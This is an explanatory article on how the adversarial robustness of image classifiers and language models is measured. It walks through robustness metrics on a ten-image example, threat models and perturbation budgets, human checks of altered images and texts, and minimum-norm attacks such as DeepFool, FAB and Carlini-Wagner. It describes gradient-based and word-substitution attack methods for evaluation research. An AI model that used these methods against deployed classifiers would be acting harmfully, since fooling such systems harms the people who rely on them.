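# How the adversarial robustness of language and vision models is measured

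## Three measures of robustness, computed on one small example

The adversarial robustness of a machine-learning model is its resistance to inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Such an alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is chosen to produce a wrong output but should not change the right answer. For example, if someone changes the pixels in a photograph of a pig by amounts too small to see, the photograph still shows a pig, and a model that now answers "airliner" has made an error. For a language model, the perturbation might be a misspelling or a swapped synonym.

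Researchers measure robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack, or how often its output stays the same across altered copies of an input. These three measures can give very different numbers for the same model, and an example with ten images is enough to show why.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

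A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest logit. If the logits are 4.1 for "pig", 3.8 for "airliner" and −2 for "teapot", the output is "pig" by a margin of 0.3. Any change to the pixels that raises "airliner" by 0.4 relative to "pig" changes the output.

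Finding such a change is easier than it sounds, because an attacker can use the same tool that developers use to train the network. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores move away from the right label, and on its gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable quantity. Developers adjust the network's internal parameters to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), explains that an attacker keeps those parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

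A linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values, shows how tiny changes add up. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, about 0.03, the score shifts by 0.96. Moving each value up or down by the same amount at random typically shifts the score by only 0.017, since the moves mostly cancel. The attacker's shift is about 55 times larger, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. Deep networks are not linear, but the arithmetic helps explain why *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) objected to treating the problem as a defect specific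 to deep networks.

Attacks of this sort are older than deep learning, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to papers on fooling spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and one by Christian Szegedy, independently began using gradients to find the perturbations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They stated the search as an optimisation problem: find the shortest perturbation r such that the network assigns a chosen wrong label to x + r, while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all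 the altered pictures printed in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is less than two steps out of 255.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also used the size of the perturbation to compare networks. On handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 made a small network with a 1.64% error rate misclassify every image. For a heavily constrained linear classifier, the figure was 0.14. By that measure the classifier was more than twice as robust, but it misclassified 20% of unaltered test digits.

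### The three measures on ten images

Suppose a test set holds ten images, and suppose somebody knows the exact minimal perturbation of each: the size of the smallest allowed change that makes the model's output wrong. Size here means the largest change to any single pixel value, which is one of several possible distances, in units of 1/255. The ten sizes are

0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 20.

A zero marks an image that the model gets wrong even when it is unmodified. There are two of those, so accuracy on the unmodified images, called clean accuracy, is 80%.

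*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the mean and the median as the common ways to summarize such sizes in one number. The median over all ten images is 4, halfway between 3 and 5. Over the eight images that the model initially gets right, it is 6. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees "median minimal perturbation: 6/255" cannot tell which one it is unless the report also states which images were included.

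Accuracy under attack depends on a budget, the largest perturbation size that the evaluator allows. At a budget of 8/255, an image counts as correct only if its minimal perturbation is larger than 8. Three of the ten images, those at 9, 12 and 20, meet this condition, so accuracy under attack is 30%. Clean accuracy is accuracy under attack at a budget of zero.

The attack success rate measures the same result by counting the attacker's successes, and it also depends on the denominator. The attack turns five of the eight initially correct images into errors, a success rate of 62.5%. An evaluator who counts all ten images and treats the two existing errors as successes gets 70%. Only the 70% figure and the 30% accuracy add up to 100%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly before its altered version can count as an adversarial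 example.

Another choice of denominator can make a weaker attack look stronger. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares attacks by their average perturbation size over the initially correct images on which each attack succeeds, and treats a lower average as better. On the ten images, a perfect attack averages 59/8, or about 7.4. An attack that fails on the hardest image, which needs a perturbation of 20, but matches the perfect attack on the other seven averages 39/7, or about 5.6. These averages are safe to compare only between attacks that succeed on the same images.

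Consistency, the remaining measure, depends on the model's outputs for particular altered copies, so it can't be calculated from the ten sizes. Suppose an evaluator makes four randomly altered copies of each image, all within 8/255, and runs the model on all forty. If 37 outputs match the output for the corresponding original, consistency is 37/40, or 92.5%, and the flip rate is 7.5%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct labels, because a copy that keeps a wrong label counts as consistent. Other formulas exist for outputs that are harder to compare than labels.

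### From minimal perturbations to a robustness curve

The budget of 8/255 was arbitrary. Repeating the count at every budget gives the robustness curve, which is accuracy under attack plotted against ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as

ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N,

where dᵢ is the minimal perturbation of image i and N is the number of images. The curve is therefore the ten sizes in another form. It starts at the clean accuracy and drops by a tenth each time ε reaches the minimal perturbation of another image.

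| Budget ε (units of 1/255) | Accuracy under attack | Width of step | Area under step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 2 | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 to 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 to 7 | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 7 to 9 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 9 to 12 | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 12 to 20 | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 20 and above | 0% | | 0 |

Each step includes its left end and excludes its right end. The areas sum to 5.9, which is also the mean of the ten minimal perturbations, 59/10. The two are equal because each image adds a height of 1/N to the curve while ε is below dᵢ and nothing afterwards, so it contributes an area of dᵢ/N. Summing these areas over all the images gives the mean. The equality holds only if the images that the model already gets wrong count as zeros in the mean. Over the eight correct images alone, the mean is about 7.4, but the area is still 5.9.

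The area, which equals the mean minimal perturbation, is sensitive to a few very robust images. The image with a minimal perturbation of 20 contributes 2.0 of the 5.9. If its minimal perturbation had been 60, the mean would have risen to 9.9, while the median and the accuracy at 8/255 would have stayed the same. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) makes a related criticism of a metric based on the area under the accuracy curve, which includes the entire curve above the level of random guessing regardless of the range of perturbations expected in the planned application.

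A single point on the curve has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show how models compare at other budgets. Imagine a second model with minimal perturbations of 0 for two images and 6 for the other eight. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for the original model. At 8/255, its accuracy is 0%, compared with 30% for the original. The second model has a higher median (6 against 4, over all ten images) but a lower mean (4.8 against 5.9). Which model is more robust depends on which perturbations matter. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the curve for this reason. The problem also occurs in practice. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at different budgets. Under one common distance, 17 of the models moved by at least five places.

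*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which proposed the name, plots the share of errors, so its curve rises with ε instead of falling. The paper also plots a "margin curve", which counts the inputs whose output some perturbation within ε can change, whether or not that output was correct to begin with. The margin curve starts at zero for every model. Drawing it for the ten images would require two more numbers, because a minimal perturbation of 0 shows that the model is wrong but not how large a perturbation is needed to change the wrong label.

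### Searching for the worst change, and sampling changes

At the same budget, the model has a consistency of 92.5% on the ten images and an accuracy under attack of 30%. Part of the gap arises because the two images the model gets wrong can count towards consistency but never towards accuracy. Most of it comes from how the evaluator picks the perturbations. A random copy tests one point in the region around an image, whereas an attack fails the image if there is an error anywhere in that region. If the model is wrong on 5% of the allowed perturbations of an image, four random copies will all keep the right label with probability 0.95⁴, about 81%, but a competent search will still find an error.

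In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of adversarial perturbations and random noise on digit classifiers. One classifier had a 2% error rate on unaltered test images. Perturbations designed against it, with an average size of 0.062, raised the error rate to 100%, while random noise of nearly the same size, 0.06, raised it to 2.2%.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer and starker case, a conventionally trained image network, ResNet-18, tested on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 94.85%. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, accuracy was 0.0%. Under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, the average probability of a correct output was 97.64%. The denominators again differ. The noise score covers only images that the network initially got right, so it can exceed the clean accuracy, whereas the attack score covers all images. Multiplying 0.9764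 by the clean accuracy of 0.9485 gives a roughly comparable noise score of about 93%, which is still 93 points above the accuracy under attack.

The same tests included a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples, which scored 46.34% under AutoAttack and 99.63% under the noise. The two networks' scores differed by 46 points under the attack and by 2 under the noise. The sampled measure showed a wide gap only with much larger noise, up to 0.12, under which the conventional network scored 47.07% and the adversarially trained one 94.85%.

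Researchers disagree about which kind of measure deserves more attention. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sampled kind, which they call probabilistic robustness, is closer to what most applications need, because keeping the risk of error below an acceptable level is often enough. Carlini and colleagues point to rare failures, which sampling can easily miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it quickly. The first argument holds for random errors such as sensor noise, and the second holds for deliberate attacks, such as a person searching for wording that gets past a spam filter.

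Papers also disagree about what a sampled measure should count. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) measures the probability that the prediction stays unchanged under random perturbation, which is consistency in the sense used for the forty copies. Even a very inaccurate model can have perfect consistency. Zhang and colleagues exclude images that the model gets wrong before perturbation, because they don't consider being "robustly wrong" meaningful robustness. The two definitions differ only on those images, since a prediction that starts out correct stays correct as long as it doesn't change.

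### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

So far the ten minimal perturbations were known exactly. In practice, an evaluator has only the perturbations an attack finds, and an attack can show that a model is weak but not that it is robust. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 7 that causes an error, anyone can run the model on the altered image and confirm that the minimal perturbation is 7 or less. If the attack finds no perturbation that causes an error, there may be none, or the search may have missed it.

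Suppose the attack finds no perturbation smaller than 14 for the image whose true minimal perturbation is 7. Measured accuracy at a budget of 8/255 rises from 30% to 40%, the measured mean from 5.9 to 6.6, and the median over correct images from 6 to 7. The attack success rate over correct images drops from 62.5% to 50%, even though the model has not changed. Mistakes by the attack can only make the model look more robust, so a measured minimal perturbation or accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true value for those images, and a measured attack success rate is a lower bound. The measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one everywhere. Bounds in the other direction have to come from mathematical proof, as Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*.

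How loose the upper bound is depends on the search and can't be determined from the result alone. The loss of a neural network has many local peaks, and a gradient search may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues describe experiments that started the search from many random points around each image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is reassuring about those networks, but according to the notes, a much higher peak could exist where the search never goes. NIST describes a less reassuring history across the field, in which inventors tested their defences against weak attacks and stronger attacks later broke them.

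Random copies are also a weak attack. Three of the forty copies changed the model's output, so they can have exposed at most three of the eight initially correct images. An evaluator who relied on them alone would report an accuracy under attack of at least 50%, when the true figure is 30%. The 92.5% consistency figure, by contrast, estimates an average. It may be too high or too low, and more copies will bring it closer to the truth. More random copies would also lower the 50%, but perhaps very slowly. Carlini and colleagues see this as the source of the whole subject's difficulty, because a few hundred or a few thousand samples are usually enough to estimate an average, but no comparable method exists for a worst case.

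## Deciding which changes to an input are allowed

The ten-image example measured each perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value. Another distance measure would have changed every number that followed. An evaluator therefore starts by specifying which changes an attacker may make, what the attacker knows about the model, and how many tries the attacker gets. This specification is called a threat model.

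For images, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, write the set of allowed images as

Δ(x) = {x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}.

Each of the n values in the altered image x′ must be between 0 and 1, and its distance d from the original x must not exceed the budget ε. The evaluator chooses d and ε. The correct answer isn't part of the formula, so the evaluator assumes that it is the same for every image in the set. People who checked this assumption found that it is sometimes false.

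### Four distances and their usual budgets

Most evaluations of image classifiers use one of four distances, called ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each combines all the changes to an image's pixel values into one number. The budgets in the table are the reference settings Scionis and colleagues give for AutoAttack. They are conventions, and ℓ0 has no established benchmark.

| Distance | Size of a perturbation | Usual budget, CIFAR-10 | Usual budget, ImageNet | Size when all 3,072 CIFAR-10 values change by 8/255 |
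|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | none | none | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 40 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 8/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |

The last column shows how loosely the budgets correspond to one another. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the perturbation's ℓ2 size is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is over three times the usual ℓ2 budget. Its ℓ1 size is eight times the usual ℓ1 budget. An attacker who changes all values equally can move each by only about 2.3/255 before exceeding the ℓ2 budget.

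The ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets also allow changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three colour values and each value changes by 1. None of the three budgets allows every change that another allows, so accuracy under one can't be converted into accuracy under another.

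The ratios also differ between datasets. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, usually given to classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twice the usual budget, and an ℓ1 size of about 2,361, 59 times the usual budget. Some papers use other budgets. Liang and colleagues, following an earlier paper, used an ℓ2 budget of 4.7 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

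The distance an evaluator picks affects which weaknesses the test can find. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model may resist small changes spread over the whole image, which ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets allow, but be much weaker against large changes to a few values, which ℓ0 and ℓ1 budgets allow.

### Rotations, patches and perceptual distances

All four distances compare two images value by value, so they greatly overstate the size of changes that only move things. If a 32-by-32 picture of one-pixel-wide vertical black and white stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, every value changes by 1. The ℓ∞ size of this change is about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget and its ℓ2 size is more than 100 times the budget, but the picture still shows stripes.

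For shifts and rotations, evaluators can set the budget in pixels and degrees instead. Wang and colleagues describe a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that calls resistance to such changes "spatial robustness" and groups it with accidental data corruption rather than adversarial attacks. For a patch attack, the evaluator limits the area of a small region, which the attacker may fill with anything, as if putting a sticker on the object. A 5-by-5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but its ℓ2 size can reach 8.7.

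Perceptual distances are designed to match human vision more closely. One of them, LPIPS, is the ℓ2 distance between a trained network's internal activations on the two images, so it depends on which network is used. Attacks are also harder to run within an LPIPS budget, because the standard gradient attack returns to the nearest allowed image after each step, and this is easy to calculate for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not for LPIPS. Liang and colleagues ran four attacks on one model with an LPIPS budget of 0.5. The success rates were 38.5%, 56.8%, 97.0% and 100%, and for the attack that scored 56.8%, another 41.6% of the final images exceeded the budget. An evaluator who ran only the weakest attack would have reported 61.5% accuracy under attack for a model with no measurable robustness.

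Some attacks don't use pixel distance. They recolour parts of a picture or regenerate it with an image generator, and the result is supposed to look untouched. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks on 346 people, who rated real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack would pass if the average ratings for real and altered images differed by at most 0.2, but all six failed. Images from the closest attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for real images. Images from the attack that fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of images, averaged −1.69, against 1.03 for real images.

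Automatic image-quality metrics could not replace the participants, because taken together they ranked the most conspicuous of the six attacks as the best. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, while an ℓp distance takes one line of code. This convenience is probably a large part of why ℓp budgets remain the norm despite their faults. Anyone can check whether an image obeys them, and two laboratories will get the same answer.

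The study measured whether people notice a change to an input, not whether the change alters the correct answer. For example, people would easily notice a garish red tint in a picture of a lizard, but the correct label would still be "lizard".

### Changes to text

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255. The smallest edit swaps, adds or removes a whole character, and a careful reader can usually see it unless the new character looks the same as the old one or has no width on the screen. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces invisibility with four possible requirements: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not make a reader suspect tampering. Which of these matter depends on the attacker. A student trying to get past a plagiarism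 checker needs correct grammar, while someone distributing a pirated document to willing readers doesn't need to hide the changes.

Character edits are the easiest changes to count. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Morris and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this measure with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" takes four edits and changes the meaning. A badly misspelled version, with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's", remains readable but takes nine edits, so a limit of five would exclude it while allowing the change to "winter's".

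Attacks that substitute words usually require the new word to resemble the old one. They represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that words with similar uses get similar lists, and accept a swap only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Many attacks compare embeddings of the whole sentence in the same way, and some also limit the number of words changed. These checks can miss changes in meaning because words with similar uses can have opposite meanings. In tests by Morris and colleagues, one attack changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The classifier switched its verdict from negative to positive, which was not clearly a mistake.

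Added text leaves every original word in place, so the natural way to limit it is by length. But a length limit doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. A sentence about the weather at the end of a film review doesn't change the verdict, whereas a shorter one saying that the review was ironic reverses it. Edit distance is useless for judging paraphrases of the whole input, because a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. The evaluator has to judge meaning directly, and check in each dataset that the paraphrases preserve it.

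A distance that suits one of these kinds of change fails on another. Checking only that a change preserves meaning isn't enough either, because the right answer depends on the task. Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

### Do altered images keep their label?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is large enough to change what people see. The team had trained a model to a then-record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those images and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified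 the originals.

People's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most people gave the same wrong answer as the model. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

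Assuming people would classify the remaining 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A model that matched human accuracy would therefore score about 10 percentage points below 100%. When the team dropped the 727 invalid images, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

These figures are rough. Three colleagues are a small and unusual sample. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and some of those photographs may be hard for people too. The perturbation therefore probably doesn't account for all of the missing 10%. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which perturbations designed against robust networks fooled people more easily than those designed against ordinary ones. If those results hold, invalid images most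 affect the scores at the top of the rankings, where a few points separate the models.

Newer checks on other kinds of image had more favourable results. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric patterns into ten classes, with 25 images at each level of difficulty and no time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) reports a much larger test, using generated images in which an element other than the main subject carries the attack. For each of 5,400 images, three annotators chose the main subject from four options, including the wrong label the attacker wanted. They chose the original subject 99.74% to 99.93% of the time, depending on the condition.

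Both results are compatible with the one from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at images that a very robust model had misclassified, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. Choosing among four options is also easier than choosing among ten, and when people are asked about the main subject, the classifier might still reasonably report a second object in the image. Researchers have to test whether the labels remain correct for each combination of images, attack and budget.

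Tests that allow only small changes miss another kind of failure, in which a picture changes so much that it should get a new label but the model keeps the old one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies perturbations that cause this failure. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

### Do altered texts keep their label?

Early results for text were much worse. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate how far they agreed that the changes preserved each example's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the average of 4 that would have meant people agreed. The wording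 of the question mattered because people who are asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to any pair that shares most of its words.

The team used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds, 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, the same search produced texts with average ratings between 3.94 and 4.18, but its success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets. It dropped from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Nearly all of the apparent weakness of these models (versions of BERT, a language model from 2018) had come from a loose definition of an allowed change.

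Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack had the higher success rate, at 95.0% compared with TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the strict ones.

A change in meaning does not always change the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people whether reviews were positive or negative, mixing originals with successful examples from nine word-based attacks. People agreed with the dataset's label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper concludes that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals, so the difference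 of about 17 points is a fairer estimate of the attacks' effect.

Agreement varied widely across the nine attacks. It was 55.4% for two of them, barely better than guessing, and 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below agreement on the original reviews. So TextFooler often changes a review's meaning but usually preserves its sentiment. An evaluator who only needs the label to stay the same can accept more of its examples than the ratings of meaning would suggest.

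Human checks can also exclude altered inputs for reasons other than a change in meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered inputs for several language tasks, kept only examples that its annotators approved. For most attacks, they rejected more than 85% of the examples, and no attack had a success rate above 10 or 11% after the rejected examples were removed. Some rejected examples had changed in meaning, while others were ambiguous enough that the annotators disagreed.

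Automatic measures of meaning don't reliably catch these problems. A clear example comes from a 2024 competition in attacking systems that detect misinformation. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report that their word-level attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. Against the most heavily checked model, on the fact-checking data, its altered texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of meaning and 0.97 on character similarity. When the organisers had people read a sample, 7% of the texts had kept their meaning, 63% had changed it, and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect the cause is their method of choosing words, which looks for a replacement that fits the context and may well pick an antonym.

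That entry did worst in the human check, but other entries also often changed the meaning of the text. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, which records the competition's human judgements, shows that 318 of 680 samples (47%) kept their meaning. The readers agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports a better figure for a weaker requirement. It tests detectors of AI-written text against 36 ways of altering the text. Three annotators read 300 pairs of texts and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.71. A rewrite that turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable" would still be on topic, even though its meaning had changed. That may be acceptable for this task, since the right answer depends on who wrote the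 text and not on its opinion of a film.

### What the attacker knows

Results for the same model, images and budget can vary greatly depending on what the attacker is allowed to see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Fazla and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only the predicted label, and call those who also see the probabilities "grey-box". Many other papers use "black-box" for both, so researchers should specify which outputs the attack used.

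Liang and colleagues compared black-box and white-box attacks on a model with 75.0% clean accuracy on the 100-class version of ImageNet. At an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, accuracy was 63.1% under Square, a black-box attack, and 42.7% under APGD, a white-box attack. On a CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the gap was much smaller, 71.6% against 68.0%. Subtracting a fixed amount from a black-box score therefore doesn't reliably predict the white-box score. The black-box score measures robustness to one particular attack made without the model's parameters. It is only an upper bound on robustness to an attacker who has them, and sometimes a very loose one.

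The number of queries also matters for a black-box attack. In tests by Morris and colleagues with loose limits on input changes, TextFooler queried the model an average of 77 times per film review, and GeneticAttack about 3,226 times. GeneticAttack's success rate was four points higher, but an attacker whom the service cuts off after a few hundred queries could not achieve that gain.

In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the perturbation against a different model and then tries it on the target. A successful attack proves that the target has the weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the two models differ. The same problem affects any fixed collection of altered inputs, including *Adversarial GLUE*, when it is used to test a model that the collection's makers never attacked. A newer model may score well because it is more robust, or because nobody searched for errors specific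 to it.

The human accuracy of 90.46% on CIFAR-10 is also a transfer result. AutoAttack designed the perturbations against the network, with full access to its parameters, and the three people then classified the perturbed images. The figure shows how often the right object is still visible in the picture, which an evaluator needs to know when choosing a perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how well people would do if someone could attack them directly, as AutoAttack attacked the network.

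## Estimating the smallest perturbation that flips an image classifier

Once the threat model is fixed, an evaluator can look for the minimal perturbation of each image. The ten-image example simply listed these sizes. In practice, each one is the answer to a minimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here y is the correct label of the image x, f(x + δ) is the model's label for the altered image, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation δ, measured by the chosen norm, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. A search for the smallest δ is called a minimum-norm attack.

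*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* notes that finding the smallest perturbation that flips a neural network's prediction is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Exact solvers exist for some networks but are too slow for large ones. Attacks approximate the answer instead, and many build on the linear classifier, for which a short formula gives the exact answer.

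### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 and returns one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. (This example ignores the rule that pixel values lie between 0 and 1.) The input x = (2, 1) has a score of 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so a perturbation has to lower the score by 3 to reach the boundary between the labels. Lowering x₁ by 1 reduces the score by 3, and raising x₂ by 1 reduces it by 4.

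The smallest change that does this depends on how distance is measured. Under ℓ1, which adds up the changes, the attacker should change only the second value, where each unit has the most effect. Under ℓ∞, which counts only the largest change, the attacker should change both values equally, since this gives the same distance as changing one. Under ℓ2, the attacker should move straight towards the boundary, which changes each value in proportion to its weight.

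| Distance | Divide the score of 3 by | Minimal size | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight, 4 | 0.75 | (0, +0.75) |
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.6 | (−0.36, +0.48) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights, 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (−3/7, +3/7) |

Each of these perturbations moves the image exactly to the boundary, and moving it slightly further changes the label. With more than two labels, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each wrong label, using the difference between its score and the correct label's score, and keeps the smallest perturbation.

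Limits on the values can change the smallest perturbation. Suppose the second value may not exceed 1.5. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions still satisfy this limit, but the ℓ1 solution would raise the value to 1.75. Cutting that back to 1.5 leaves a score of 1, so the label doesn't change. To remove the remaining 1, the attacker must also lower the first value by 1/3, which raises the minimal ℓ1 size from 0.75 to 0.83.

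### Repeating the linear step

A neural network's scores are not linear, but their gradients at any image give a good linear approximation nearby. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this approximation in an attack. It treats the network as linear at the current image, computes the distance to the boundary of each wrong label, and moves to the nearest boundary. If the label hasn't changed, it recomputes the gradients at the new point and takes another step. At the end it enlarges the whole perturbation by 2%, because the steps tend to stop right on the boundary. Fewer than three steps were usually enough.

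DeepFool can overestimate the minimal perturbation even when the input is a single number. Suppose the score is 4 − x² and the search starts at x = 1. The score there is 3 and its slope is −2, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 1.5 away, at x = 2.5. The score at x = 2.5 is −2.25, so the label has changed and the search stops, returning 1.5, or 1.53 with the extra 2%. DeepFool has no step for moving back toward the actual boundary at x = 2. That boundary is only 1 away from the start, so the estimate is too large by half.

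The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack was designed to correct this. Each step combines a move from the current point with a move from the original image, which keeps the search from drifting too far from it. Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. It also accounts for the limits on pixel values when calculating each step, whereas DeepFool moves first and clips invalid values afterwards.

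DeepFool was still much more accurate than the quickest method of its time, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the ℓ2 size of each perturbation by the ℓ2 size of its image and averaged the results. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.12 with the fast gradient sign method and 0.023 with DeepFool, so the same network appeared about five times as robust under the first attack as under the second. Szegedy and colleagues' numerical optimiser gave 0.024, but it took over 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for DeepFool.

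Such errors don't always cancel out when the same attack measures two models. The DeepFool paper describes a network that received extra training on one-step adversarial examples. DeepFool measurements showed that the network first lost robustness. The one-step method did not detect this loss and later overestimated the benefit of the training.

### Trading size against misclassification

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition that the model must be wrong with a penalty for being right. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

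‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where g measures how far the model is from giving a chosen wrong label. The best version of g that they found is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the chosen label, or zero if the chosen label already leads. In the earlier example with logits of 4.1 for "pig" and 3.8 for "airliner", g is 0.3 if the chosen label is "airliner". The constant c sets the price of not yet having fooled the model.

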